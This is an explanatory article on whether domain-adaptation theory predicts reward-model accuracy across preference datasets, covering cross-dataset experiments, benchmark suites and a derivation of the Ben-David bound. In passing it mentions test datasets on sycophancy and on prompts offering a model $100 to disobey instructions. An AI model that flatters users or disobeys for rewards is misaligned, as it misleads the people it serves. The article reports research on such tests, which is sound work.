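# Do domain-adaptation bounds predict how reward models perform on other preference datasets?

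## What does it mean for a reward model to lose accuracy on another dataset?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that gives a numerical score to a response to a prompt. Developers train it on judgments about which of two responses is better, then use its scores to train a language model to produce responses that people like. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Judgments cost money to collect, so many developers reuse public ones. Shen, Sharma and Qin, in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, observe that reward models are often trained on a few public datasets, and *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024) counts more than 200 models trained on one of them, Anthropic's HH-RLHF. These reward models then have to score responses unlike those in their training data, and they are often less accurate on them.

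Domain adaptation is the branch of learning theory that covers this situation. Its best-known results bound a model's error on new data by its error on the old data plus a measure of how different the two datasets are. Whether these bounds predict anything about reward models depends first on how we measure a loss of accuracy, and the two reasonable ways to measure it can give very different results.

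### Preference pairs and scores

A preference pair is a prompt with two responses and a label saying which one was preferred. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a collection of people's feedback on many language models. The prompt asks who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, and added that political positions change and that the user should check a recent source. The user preferred GPT-4's answer. The label records that choice but not the reason for it, which may have been that the answer was more up to date, longer or more cautious.

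To build a reward model, developers usually take a pretrained language model, remove its final output layer and attach a part that returns a single number. Call that number r(x, y) for prompt x and response y. The model scores each response separately, and the comparison comes from subtracting one score from the other. The standard link between scores and labels is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

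P(A preferred to B, given x) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% probability of being preferred, and a lead of one point raises the higher-scoring response's probability to 73%. Training adjusts the scores to make the observed labels as likely as possible, by minimising the average of −log σ(score of the preferred response − score of the other) over all the pairs. Because the formula uses only differences between scores, adding the same amount to every score leaves the likelihood unchanged, as Liu and colleagues point out. A score of 3 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with other scores.

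Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the preferred response gets the higher score. Guessing achieves 50%. Suppose that on four pairs the preferred response leads by 2.0, 0.5, 0.1 and −1.0 points. The model orders three of the four correctly, so its accuracy is 75%, and its average training loss is 0.64. If the third lead drops from 0.1 to −0.1, the loss rises only to 0.66, but accuracy falls to 50%. Accuracy depends only on the sign of each score difference, so a very small change in the scores can lower it sharply on a test set full of near-ties.

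### The datasets

In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on five public preference datasets and tested the models across datasets. Earlier tests, including those by Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) in *UltraFeedback*, used a sixth, the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP). The lengths below are in tokens, the word fragments that language models process.

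| Dataset | Who wrote the responses | Who labelled the pairs | Pairs | Mean length of preferred response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH-RLHF, helpful part | Anthropic's language models | Crowdworkers, mostly in the US | about 118,000 | 56 |
| Anthropic HH-RLHF, harmless part | Anthropic's language models | Crowdworkers, mostly in the US | about 44,000 | 38 |
| UltraFeedback | 17 models, four per prompt | GPT-4 | 340,025 | 275 |
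| HelpSteer3-Preference | 17 models, two per prompt | 3 to 5 vetted annotators per pair | 40,476 | 389 |
| SHP | Reddit users | Reddit voters | about 385,000 | 174 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Llama-family models | Over 28 annotators working with AI | 166,800 | 82 |
| RAIL | Unclear | Unclear | 7,862 for training | 47 |

For HH-RLHF, crowdworkers chatted with a model and chose between two replies at each turn (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). They chose the more helpful reply in the helpful part of the dataset. In the harmless part, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful reply, so the other one counts as preferred. GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback by scoring each response for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Each prompt has four responses, which give up to six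 pairs. A popular shortened version, described in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025), pairs the top-scored response with a random other and drops the remaining pairs.

For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recruited more than 6,400 annotators to label conversations about general topics, science, code and languages other than English. SHP has no annotators. In *Predicting Helpful Responses*, Stevens (2023) reports that its makers looked for Reddit comments that gained more support than earlier ones despite being less visible, and inferred that the forum preferred them. Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024) collected separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness in *PKU-SafeRLHF*. Le and colleagues mention that RAIL's labels are based on several responsible-AI criteria, but don't identify the writers or labellers. RAIL's publisher, Responsible AI Labs, lists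 a dataset called RAIL-HH-10K, whose name suggests that it derives from Anthropic's data.

Two studies that name the same dataset may well have tested on different pairs. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Preference Re-ranking* (2025) uses 83,400 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, about half the number in the table, while Le and colleagues train on 26,874. In *RLHF Workflow*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) kept only the 93,301 SHP pairs in which one comment had more than twice the other's votes, and the SHP length in the table comes from that subset. They also measured 82 tokens for preferred responses in HH-RLHF, while Le and colleagues found 56 in the helpful part.

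### Two ways to measure the loss

Call the dataset that a model trains on the source and the different one that it faces in the test the target. Write A(S→T) for the pairwise accuracy on T of a model trained on S, always on pairs held out from training. Then:

accuracy drop = A(S→S) − A(S→T)

target gap = A(T→T) − A(S→T)

The accuracy drop is the difference between a model's accuracy on the dataset it was trained for and its accuracy on another dataset, the target. The target gap is the difference in accuracy, on the target, between that model and a model of the same kind trained there. A developer needs the drop to decide how far to trust a published test score, and the gap to decide whether to pay for labels on the target. Le and colleagues report a gap of this kind for source models trained on labels from a weaker model, and they separate the effect of those weaker labels from the effect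 of changing datasets.

The drop minus the gap is A(S→S) − A(T→T). This is the difference in accuracy between a model trained and tested on S and one trained and tested on T, so it doesn't depend on transfer. Label noise is one big influence on it.

If a fraction n of a dataset's labels are wrong at random, a model that picks the truly better response with frequency a will have a measured accuracy of a(1 − n) + (1 − a)n. Even a perfect model, with a = 1, would have a measured accuracy of only 1 − n because of the label noise.

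Suppose there are two preference datasets, Clean, with 5% of its labels wrong, and Noisy, with 25% wrong. Each is used to train a reward model that picks the truly better response in 90% of the pairs from its own dataset. The model trained on Clean is also right on 90% of Noisy's pairs, but the model trained on Noisy is right on only 75% of Clean's.

| Source → target | Accuracy at home | Accuracy on target | Target-trained model on target | Accuracy drop | Target gap |
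|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean → Noisy | 86% | 70% | 70% | 16 points | 0 points |
| Noisy → Clean | 70% | 72.5% | 86% | −2.5 points | 13.5 points |

The first model loses 16 points even though it transfers perfectly, while the second gains accuracy even though it transfers badly. Someone who compared only the change in accuracy would therefore choose the wrong source dataset.

Something like this happens with real data. A reward model that Le and colleagues trained on RAIL's original labels lost about 21 points of accuracy on Anthropic's harmless pairs, but it was only 2.3 points less accurate there than a model trained on those pairs. Noise may not fully explain the drop, since the Anthropic pairs could also be harder to judge.

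It is hard to say how noisy the real labels are. Bai and colleagues compared their own choices with those of their crowdworkers on about 320 pairs and found agreement of about 63%. They called this poor but suspected that the sample was unrepresentative. Cui and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with individual human judges 59.7% of the time, where chance is 33% because ties count as a third option. The humans agreed with one another no more often. Wang and colleagues kept the three annotations of each pair that agreed best and discarded the pair if even those were far apart. Their agreement statistic after this filtering is 0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but the filter removed much of the disagreement. These numbers use different scales, so they can't be used to rank the datasets' accuracy ceilings precisely. Still, they suggest that HelpSteer3 probably has a higher ceiling than Anthropic's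 helpful pairs, which is consistent with the home accuracies of 79.3% and 72.6%, respectively, that Le and colleagues report for their larger Llama model.

### Input shift and labelling shift

The source and target datasets can differ in two ways. In input shift, which statisticians call covariate shift, the prompts and responses change but the rule that decides preferences stays the same. In labelling shift, the rule itself changes, so the same prompt with the same two responses gets a different label, or the same label with a different probability.

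Anthropic's helpful pairs contain a fairly clean case of input shift. The first 44,000 came from an early model. Another 52,000 came from a procedure that typically drew 16 responses and kept the one an earlier reward model scored highest, and 22,000 more came from models already trained with RLHF. The responses improved while the instruction to the crowdworkers stayed the same, although the group of workers changed somewhat. Bai and colleagues found that accuracy falls when both responses in a pair score highly, and falls further as the score threshold rises. They suggest that this happens because good responses are harder to tell apart, the training data contain few of them, and two good responses tend to have similar scores.

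Input shift can lower even a perfect reward model's accuracy by bringing more pairs with similar true scores into the target dataset. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, labellers choose the lower-scored of two responses 38% of the time when the true scores differ by half a point, so a model that reproduced the true scores exactly would reach only 62% accuracy on such pairs.

PKU-SafeRLHF is the best example of labelling shift because Ji and colleagues had the same pairs labelled twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. If a user asks for help with a crime, a detailed reply can be labelled more helpful and a refusal more harmless. When a reward model is trained on one set of labels and tested on the other, the prompts and responses stay the same. If the two sets agree on 60% of pairs, a model that predicts the first set perfectly scores exactly 60% on the second. A distance between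 datasets computed from the text alone is zero here however much accuracy drops, so a theory that relies on such a distance can't predict the drop. Labelling shift can also push accuracy below chance. Bai and colleagues report that reward models trained mainly on helpfulness or mainly on harmlessness did much worse than chance on the other, although the prompts in their data differed too.

Moving between real datasets usually changes both the text and how people judge it. From Anthropic's helpful pairs to HelpSteer3, the average prompt grows from 162 tokens to 565 and the preferred response from 56 to 389. One crowdworker made a binary choice for each of Anthropic's pairs, while several vetted annotators gave graded judgments for each pair in HelpSteer3. For code, Wang and colleagues asked these annotators to check whether the program had enough comments and followed established style. The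 Reddit users whose votes determine the preferences in SHP had no instructions, and *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) includes a warning in its prompt for an AI judge of SHP pairs that people also upvote what is interesting or entertaining. Le and colleagues say that their cross-dataset tests mix these changes and cannot show how much each contributes.

It can be hard to tell which kind of shift caused even a single failure. Bai and colleagues show a test pair about US presidential elections in which the better response is an admission of ignorance and the worse one is a fluent, subtly wrong explanation. Their reward models scored the wrong explanation much higher. Bai and colleagues suggest this may be because people wrote both responses, while the training data contained only model-written ones, which would make it a case of input shift. But they also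 note that their crowdworkers did little fact-checking and often preferred responses with dead web links. Those crowdworkers might have preferred the wrong explanation too, in which case the failure would reflect labelling shift.

### What a useful prediction would have to do

The strongest kind of prediction would give the size of the drop, such as a loss of 8 points on a particular dataset, give or take 2. The formal bounds are weaker because they give only an upper limit. A guarantee that the drop will not exceed 40 points is compatible with a loss of 2 points or 30, and a developer would act differently in the two cases.

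Even if a prediction doesn't give an accurate number, it could still rank dataset pairs correctly. Suppose someone has a fixed target and wants to know which of several sources will do best on it. The target gap ranks the sources correctly because A(T→T) is the same for all of them. The accuracy drop may not, because a model trained on noisy labels has low accuracy on its own source and so has less accuracy to lose. For one fixed model and several possible targets, the drop ranks the targets by accuracy because the model's source accuracy stays the same, while the gap may not.

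A cheap alternative to either kind of prediction is to label some target pairs and measure accuracy on them. If accuracy is near 70%, a random sample of 400 labelled pairs estimates it with a standard error of about 2.3 points. A theory that needs more labels than that, or has a larger error, has little practical use as a forecast. Test-set measurements are also uncertain. Le and colleagues' HelpSteer3 test set has 915 pairs, which gives a standard error of about 1.4 points at 75% accuracy, so nobody should fault a prediction for misordering two sources whose measured accuracies differ by only a point.

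## How large are the accuracy drops between preference datasets?

Accuracy drops between preference datasets range from more than 20 points to below zero. Le and colleagues measured them within a group of three helpfulness datasets (Anthropic's helpful pairs, HelpSteer3 and UltraFeedback) and a group of three harmlessness datasets (Anthropic's harmless pairs, PKU-SafeRLHF and RAIL). They trained a reward model on one dataset, then tested it on held-out pairs from that dataset and from the other two in its group. They gave the model no examples from the other two datasets before testing it. Each accuracy is an average over three training runs.

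They mainly study whether a strong model can learn from a weaker model's labels. For comparison, they also trained strong models on the datasets' original labels, which isolates the effect of changing datasets. The accuracies below are for reward models built from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open 8-billion-parameter model from Meta. Bold marks a model's accuracy on its own dataset.

| Trained on | Tested on Anthropic helpful | Tested on HelpSteer3 | Tested on UltraFeedback |
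|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic helpful | **72.6%** | 67.8% | 71.5% |
| HelpSteer3 | 61.0% | **79.3%** | 73.5% |
| UltraFeedback | 64.7% | 71.3% | **77.3%** |

| Trained on | Tested on Anthropic harmless | Tested on PKU-SafeRLHF | Tested on RAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic harmless | **72.5%** | 92.6% | 90.2% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 64.9% | **89.3%** | 81.2% |
| RAIL | 70.2% | 96.5% | **91.1%** |

In the harmlessness group, accuracy depends more on the test set than on the training set. All three models score between 64% and 73% on Anthropic's harmless pairs and above 89% on PKU-SafeRLHF. As a result, the model trained on Anthropic's pairs scores about 20 points higher on PKU-SafeRLHF than on Anthropic's pairs, while the model trained on PKU-SafeRLHF loses 24 points when tested on Anthropic's pairs.

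Subtraction gives the accuracy drop and the target gap for each pair of datasets. The last two columns give the same quantities for Qwen3-8B, an Alibaba model of similar size.

| Source → target | Llama drop | Llama gap | Qwen drop | Qwen gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 → Anthropic helpful | 18.4 | 11.7 | 20.8 | 12.9 |
| HelpSteer3 → UltraFeedback | 5.8 | 3.8 | 7.4 | 5.6 |
| Anthropic helpful → HelpSteer3 | 4.9 | 11.6 | 6.0 | 13.9 |
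| Anthropic helpful → UltraFeedback | 1.2 | 5.8 | −3.9 | 2.2 |
| UltraFeedback → HelpSteer3 | 6.1 | 8.1 | 7.7 | 9.5 |
| UltraFeedback → Anthropic helpful | 12.6 | 8.0 | 14.4 | 8.3 |
| Anthropic harmless → PKU-SafeRLHF | −20.1 | −3.4 | −20.5 | −5.2 |
| Anthropic harmless → RAIL | −17.7 | 0.8 | −14.7 | 4.5 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF → Anthropic harmless | 24.4 | 7.7 | 23.5 | 8.2 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF → RAIL | 8.1 | 9.9 | 6.6 | 10.5 |
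| RAIL → Anthropic harmless | 20.8 | 2.3 | 22.4 | 3.1 |
| RAIL → PKU-SafeRLHF | −5.4 | −7.2 | −3.4 | −7.3 |

The Llama model trained on HelpSteer3 loses 18.4 points of accuracy when tested on Anthropic's helpful pairs, while the model trained on Anthropic's helpful pairs loses only 4.9 when tested on HelpSteer3. The drops differ because the HelpSteer3 model has higher accuracy on its own dataset. Transfer is equally poor in both directions, since each model is almost 12 points less accurate on the other dataset than the model trained there.

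The smallest positive drop is 1.2 points, from Anthropic's helpful pairs to UltraFeedback. Given the sizes of the two test sets, its standard error is about 1.4 points, so the true drop could easily be zero. A model trained on UltraFeedback is still 5.8 points more accurate on UltraFeedback than the model trained on Anthropic's pairs, so Anthropic's pairs are not a perfect substitute for UltraFeedback's.

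The drop and the gap have the same average over all the pairs in a group, because each dataset serves equally often as source and as target, so the home accuracies cancel. Across the twelve individual Llama pairs, however, the two measures correlate at only about 0.6, so a theory could predict one well and the other badly.

Two of the Llama gaps are negative, and both have PKU-SafeRLHF as the target. The model trained on PKU-SafeRLHF orders 89.3% of its test pairs correctly, while the model trained on RAIL orders 96.5% correctly, even though RAIL has less than a third as many training pairs. The difference is too large to be sampling error, since the test set has 1,222 pairs and the standard error of each accuracy is below one point. RAIL also beats PKU-SafeRLHF as a source for the Qwen model and for the two smaller models that Le and colleagues trained on original labels. Perhaps PKU-SafeRLHF's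 training labels are noisier than its test labels, or follow a slightly different rule. Training on the target doesn't always give the best accuracy there, so the target gap may compare a source with a poor alternative.

The Qwen models' accuracy drops closely match the Llama models', with a correlation of 0.99, and differ from them by 1.9 points on average. Both families have the same best source for five of the six targets. The exception is UltraFeedback, where HelpSteer3 is the better source for Llama and Anthropic's helpful pairs are the better source for Qwen. This consistency is encouraging for theories based only on the data, because they have to predict the same drop for both models. On these twelve pairs, ignoring the choice between Llama and Qwen would make such a theory's predictions only slightly less accurate, although two families of similar size are a narrow test.

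Sampling error in the test sets, roughly 0.5 to 1.5 points per accuracy, is a safer guide to the noise than the reported spread between training runs. For the models trained on original labels, no standard deviation exceeds 0.77 points, but 14 of the 36 values are exactly 0.72 or 0.77, which is odd for independent estimates. The source datasets also differ in size, from 7,862 training pairs in RAIL to 115,396 in the helpful part of Anthropic's data, so comparing them can't separate the effect of the kind of data from the effect of the amount.

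### Weaker labels and anchoring

Weak-to-strong training imitates people having to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Le and colleagues split each training set in half and trained a small model (1 billion parameters for Llama, 1.7 billion for Qwen) on the original labels of one half. The small model then labelled the other half with probabilities, and the 8-billion-parameter model learned from those labels.

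Write A_w(S→T) for the accuracy on the target of a strong model trained on these weaker labels. Its shortfall against a strong model trained on the target's original labels has two parts:

A(T→T) − A_w(S→T) = [A(T→T) − A(S→T)] + [A(S→T) − A_w(S→T)]

The first bracket, the target gap, averages 5.22 points over the 24 pairs in the two families. The second, the extra loss from weaker labels, averages only 1.15 points with the plain method. About four-fifths of the shortfall would therefore remain if the strong model had learned from the original labels. The mean target gap is 8.4 points for the helpfulness datasets but only 2.0 for the harmlessness datasets, where the negative gaps on PKU-SafeRLHF lower the mean.

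Le and colleagues suspected that training on one dataset pushes a model's internal representations towards features peculiar to that dataset. Their remedy, ANCHOR, keeps a frozen copy of the pretrained model during training. It compares the final-layer outputs of the trained model and the frozen copy for each token of a response, and adds the average squared difference to the training loss as a penalty. The frozen copy is not needed after training.

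ANCHOR reduces the extra loss from weaker labels from 1.15 points to 0.23. For example, when the Llama model is trained on HelpSteer3 and tested on Anthropic's helpful pairs, ANCHOR raises its accuracy from 54.4% to 61.2%. That is about the same as the 61.0% reached with HelpSteer3's original labels, but more than 11 points below the model trained on Anthropic's pairs. For the same transfer with Qwen, ANCHOR lowers accuracy from 59.4% to 56.8%. All the anchored models were trained on weaker labels, so these results don't show whether anchoring would also shrink the 5.22-point gap.

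The evidence for the explanation behind ANCHOR is mixed. A related method that keeps the model's parameters close to their starting values also improved transfer, which suggests that preserving something from pretraining helps. But of the three penalties Le and colleagues tried, the weakest worked best, even though its model moved furthest from the pretrained one. So keeping the representations as close as possible to the pretrained ones does not give the best results.

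A loss of pairwise accuracy also matters when a reward model has to choose among several responses. Le and colleagues had anchored Llama models pick the best of four responses to UltraFeedback prompts. The model trained on UltraFeedback picked correctly 55.5% of the time, and the model trained on HelpSteer3 48.9% of the time. This 6.6-point gap is slightly larger than the 5.3-point gap in their pairwise accuracy on the same data.

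### Earlier experiments

Earlier research had found both very good and very bad transfer. In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) constructed 69 shifts between a source and a target dataset, many of them with responses written by ChatGPT. In most of their pairs one response is clearly better, unlike many pairs in ordinary preference datasets. A reward model built from LLaMA-30B and trained on Python programming instructions judged answers to US history questions with 84% accuracy. On six of the 15 hardest shifts, however, even the methods that beat ordinary fine-tuning stayed close to chance or fell below it. Reward models trained on ordinary instructions also often fail on a dataset where the prompt offers the model $100 for disobeying the instruction. These results suggested that accuracy can hold up after a large change of topic but drop sharply after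 a small, well-chosen change.

Clymer and colleagues also used a different measure, elicitation, which divides a source-trained model's accuracy on the target by the accuracy of a model tuned on target data. For HelpSteer3 to Anthropic's helpful pairs, the Llama accuracies give an elicitation of 61.0 / 72.6, or 84%. Random guessing would get 69%, because its accuracy is 50% and the denominator is only 72.6%, so elicitation can make a weak model look good in a way that the target gap doesn't.

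They also noticed that a model tuned on the target can score well by learning an unintended cue. In their dataset on sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, a cue in the prompt perfectly predicts the correct answer. They therefore tuned and tested the comparison model on a version without the cue. Le and colleagues compared their models with ones trained on the unmodified targets, so some of their gaps may come from features that a developer wouldn't want a reward model to learn.

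Liu, Shen and colleagues (2024) ran a smaller version of the train-on-one, test-on-others experiment in *HAF-RM*, which proposes a new training method and compares it with standard training on five datasets. These include Anthropic's harmless pairs and Beaver Safe, another safety dataset. With standard training, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model trained on Beaver Safe scored 80.8% on that dataset and 70.5% on Anthropic's harmless pairs. When trained on Anthropic's harmless pairs, it scored 72.7% on those pairs and slightly higher, 74.3%, on Beaver Safe. Accuracy changed in the same directions as Le and colleagues found between PKU-SafeRLHF and Anthropic's pairs, but by much less.

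Shen and colleagues tested whether collecting more preference pairs improves reward models. They trained models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters on growing portions of four datasets: HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, PKU-SafeRLHF and a collection of votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. More data improved accuracy on held-out pairs from the same dataset. On *RewardBench* (2024), a suite of preference pairs about chat, reasoning and safety, more data often failed to help and sometimes reduced accuracy. They report that 10,000 examples from PKU-SafeRLHF beat 140,000 from HH-RLHF. UltraFeedback was the best source for chat, HH-RLHF for reasoning and PKU-SafeRLHF for safety, whatever the sample size.

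They also flipped 30% of the training labels at random. The models reached between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy on held-out pairs, and accuracy on RewardBench was similarly robust. Noise in training labels therefore seems to lower measured accuracy much less than the same noise in test labels. This may partly explain why a model trained on Anthropic's harmless pairs can score above 90% on both of the other harmlessness datasets, despite a home accuracy of only 72.5%.

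Unlike Shen and colleagues, Le and colleagues later reported accuracies in both directions between datasets, comparing each with that of a model trained on the target dataset. Work on RewardBench's successor also complicates the finding about quantity.

### Benchmark suites

A benchmark suite ranks many reward models with very different training data on a common target, a fixed collection of preference pairs. Usually no model has been trained on the suite itself, so the target gap can't be calculated. For public models, the suite also doesn't provide accuracy on the source, so the accuracy drop can't be calculated from its results either.

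*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,865 prompts in six areas: factuality, precise instruction-following, maths, safety, staying on topic and questions with several correct answers. About 70% of the prompts are previously unreleased requests from real users. In most areas, the reward model has to score the single correct response above three wrong ones, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The best model in the comparison, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, averaged 84.1%, with 98.4% on staying on topic but only 66.3% on precise instruction-following.

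Models score about 20 points lower on this suite than on the original RewardBench. The two scores aren't directly comparable, because picking the best of four responses is harder than picking the better of two. The anchored UltraFeedback model described above scored 77.4% on pairs and 55.5% on sets of four from the same dataset. That 22-point drop came from the change of format alone, so format could account for most of the difference between the two suites. Malik and colleagues also chose harder material, and the published scores don't separate the two effects.

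Their training experiments are more informative about transfer. They trained reward models from the same base models on two collections of preference pairs. The Tulu mix has about 270,000 pairs, judged by GPT-4o. The Skywork mix has about 80,000 pairs, which its makers selected from existing datasets to do well on existing benchmarks. The table shows the best Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reward model for each collection.

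| Training data | Average | Factuality | Safety | Staying on topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu mix | 69.4% | 75.4% | 86.7% | 76.2% |
| Skywork mix | 70.5% | 62.5% | 92.0% | 92.3% |
| Both | 72.8% | 74.3% | 89.6% | 90.7% |

The averages for the Tulu and Skywork mixes differ by only about one point, but the Tulu mix is 13 points better for factuality and the Skywork mix is 16 points better for staying on topic. The best source therefore depends on the kind of question, as Shen and colleagues had found. The two studies' results differ on the quantity of data. Malik and colleagues found that using only part of either collection lowered performance, and that combining the two in full gave the highest average for every base model they tested both on. More data may help when it adds a different kind of comparison, even if more of the same kind does not.

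Accuracy also depends on the base model. With the same combined data, a reward model built from the plain pretrained version of Llama 3.1 8B averaged 64.9%, compared with 72.8% for the instruction-tuned version in the table. This 7.9-point difference is larger than most of the target gaps that Le and colleagues measured, and it can't be detected by comparing datasets.

The high published correlations between suites mostly show that the suites can separate working reward models from broken ones. For 17 of their own reward models, Malik and colleagues report correlations between 0.89 and 0.98 among five sets of scores. Three of the 17 are deliberately bad models, trained on reversed labels, and they do badly everywhere. Without them, the correlation with a set of human preferences from Chatbot Arena falls from 0.94 to about 0.26 for RewardBench, and from 0.89 to about 0.46 for RewardBench 2.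 Some of this fall is unavoidable, because the remaining 14 models' scores on the human preferences all lie within four points of one another.

Two of the 17 models share a base model, a learning rate and a single pass through the data, but one was trained on the Tulu mix and the other on the Skywork mix, so comparing them isolates the effect of the training data. The Skywork-trained model scores higher on RewardBench (87.1% to 78.8%) but lower on the human preferences (61.0% to 63.5%), so a developer's choice between the two mixes would depend on the suite. Malik and colleagues also found that scores on the old and new suites agree less for public models than for their own, and suggest that developers may have tuned public models to the old suite.

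Benchmark accuracy also doesn't reliably predict how well a reward model trains a language model. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among top models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results after RLHF. In the experiments by Malik and colleagues, a reward model that scored about 73% on RewardBench 2 raised the language model's average on nine tasks only from 54.1 to 54.5. Another that scored about 50% raised the average to 60.2. The main difference seems to be that only the second reward model came from the same base model as the language model. Accuracy predicted performance much better when the reward model only had to pick the best of 16 finished responses, with a correlation of 0.87 across 113 reward models.

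A newer suite, *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026), tests whether reward models adjust to what a particular user wants. Zhou and Li generated four responses to each of 1,097 prompts, varying features such as formality, length and technicality. For each set of responses, they had language models write four new prompts, each making a different response the right one. In one example, the original request is to define armed robbery. A lawyer preparing documents needs the short, formal definition, while someone planning a safety workshop for teenagers needs the long, casual one. The labels come from this construction rather than from users' choices, although AI judges filtered the data and the researchers inspected a fifth of it by hand.

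Each response is right for one prompt and wrong for the other three. A reward model that ignored the prompt and scored only general quality would therefore get exactly 50% of the pairs right. The best of the 24 models in the study, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, got 70.0%, and one older model, RM-Mistral-7B, got 50.0%. A much larger general-purpose model that ranked all four responses at once had the best result for picking the right one, 49.3%.

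Four reward models appear in the published results of both RewardBench 2 and RMGAP:

| Reward model | RewardBench 2 | RMGAP, best of four | RMGAP, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1% | 46.6% | 68.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 78.4% | 49.2% | 70.0% |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 73.9% | 45.3% | 67.3% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 73.1% | 42.1% | 64.7% |

The first two models swap places, and the other two keep theirs. The gaps between models change more than their order. The Llama-based Skywork V2 model leads URM by 10 points on RewardBench 2 but by only 1.3 points on the best-of-four version of RMGAP.

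## What do divergence-based bounds say about preference pairs?

Under the best-known bound in domain adaptation, a model's error on the target dataset is at most the sum of three numbers: its error on the source dataset, a distance between the source and target pairs, and the lowest combined error that any single model could achieve on the two datasets. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009) proved this bound in *A theory of learning from different domains* for classifiers that sort examples into two classes. A reward model gives scores, but it becomes such a classifier when it compares two responses.

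### From scores to errors

Let z be a prompt x with two responses, A and B, in random order. A reward model r defines a classifier h, with h(z) = 1 if r(x, A) > r(x, B) and 0 otherwise. The label is 1 if the annotator preferred A. The classifier's error is the share of pairs on which h(z) differs from the label, which is one minus the pairwise accuracy if there are no ties. Let ε_S(h) be the error on the source and ε_T(h) the error on the target. The accuracy drop is ε_T(h) − ε_S(h). For the Llama model that Le and colleagues trained on HelpSteer3, ε_S(h) is 20.7%, and ε_T(h) on Anthropic's helpful pairs is 39.0%.

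Annotators don't always agree, so let f(z) be the probability that an annotator prefers A. The expected error of a classifier h on a pair z is |h(z) − f(z)|. If 70% of annotators would choose A, a classifier that chooses A has an expected error of 0.3. The labelling rule f can differ between the source and the target.

For two classifiers h and h′, ε_S(h, h′) is the share of source pairs on which they choose different responses. It doesn't depend on the labels, so anyone with the text of the pairs can compute it.

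### Measuring distance by disagreement

Ben-David and colleagues start with a bound based on the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between two datasets in the probability of any set of pairs. But two datasets with no pair in common are always at the maximum distance, since the set of all source pairs has probability 1 in the source dataset and 0 in the other. The distance also counts differences in the text that wouldn't affect any reward model's scores, and nobody can estimate it accurately from samples without further assumptions.

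Ben-David and colleagues therefore count only the differences that matter to the models under consideration. Let H be the hypothesis class, the set of all models that the training procedure could return. The HΔH-divergence is

d = 2 × the maximum, over all h and h′ in H, of |ε_S(h, h′) − ε_T(h, h′)|

The HΔH-divergence is zero if every two models in H disagree equally often on the source and the target, however different the texts look. Suppose the target is a copy of the source with the same polite closing sentence added to every response, and no model in H changes its choices because of that sentence. Then the HΔH-divergence is zero even though the total variation distance is at its maximum.

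### Deriving the bound

Let h\* be the model in H with the lowest sum of source error and target error. That sum is the joint error, λ = ε_S(h\*) + ε_T(h\*). The derivation compares the trained model, h, with h\*.

1. If h is wrong about a target pair, then either h\* is wrong about it too or the two models disagree. So ε_T(h) ≤ ε_T(h\*) + ε_T(h, h\*).
2. Both models belong to H, so the rates at which they disagree on the two datasets differ by at most half the divergence. So ε_T(h, h\*) ≤ ε_S(h, h\*) + ½d.
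3. If the two models disagree about a source pair, at least one of them is wrong. So ε_S(h, h\*) ≤ ε_S(h) + ε_S(h\*).

Substituting the third line into the second, and the result into the first, gives

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½d + λ

The argument still holds when labels are noisy. Lines 1 and 3 are true of each pair whichever label the annotator gave, so they are also true on average. In terms of the labelling rule f, the inequality |h − f| ≤ |h − h\*| + |h\* − f| holds for any f between 0 and 1.

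The bound also works in reverse. Exchanging source and target changes neither d nor λ, so ε_S(h) ≤ ε_T(h) + ½d + λ as well, and together the two inequalities say that

|ε_T(h) − ε_S(h)| ≤ ½d + λ

The left side is the size of the accuracy drop. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) mentions a two-sided bound of this kind. It puts the same limit on gains as on losses, and that limit is the same for transfer from S to T as from T to S. Between PKU-SafeRLHF and Anthropic's harmless pairs, however, the Llama models lost 24.4 points in one direction and gained 20.1 in the other. Any valid limit for this pair of datasets must be at least 24.4 points both ways, so a developer can't use it to tell which direction to avoid.

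In practice, someone has to estimate the divergence from samples, and Ben-David and colleagues add a term for the estimation error. With m pairs from each dataset it is

4 × √((2v·log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m)

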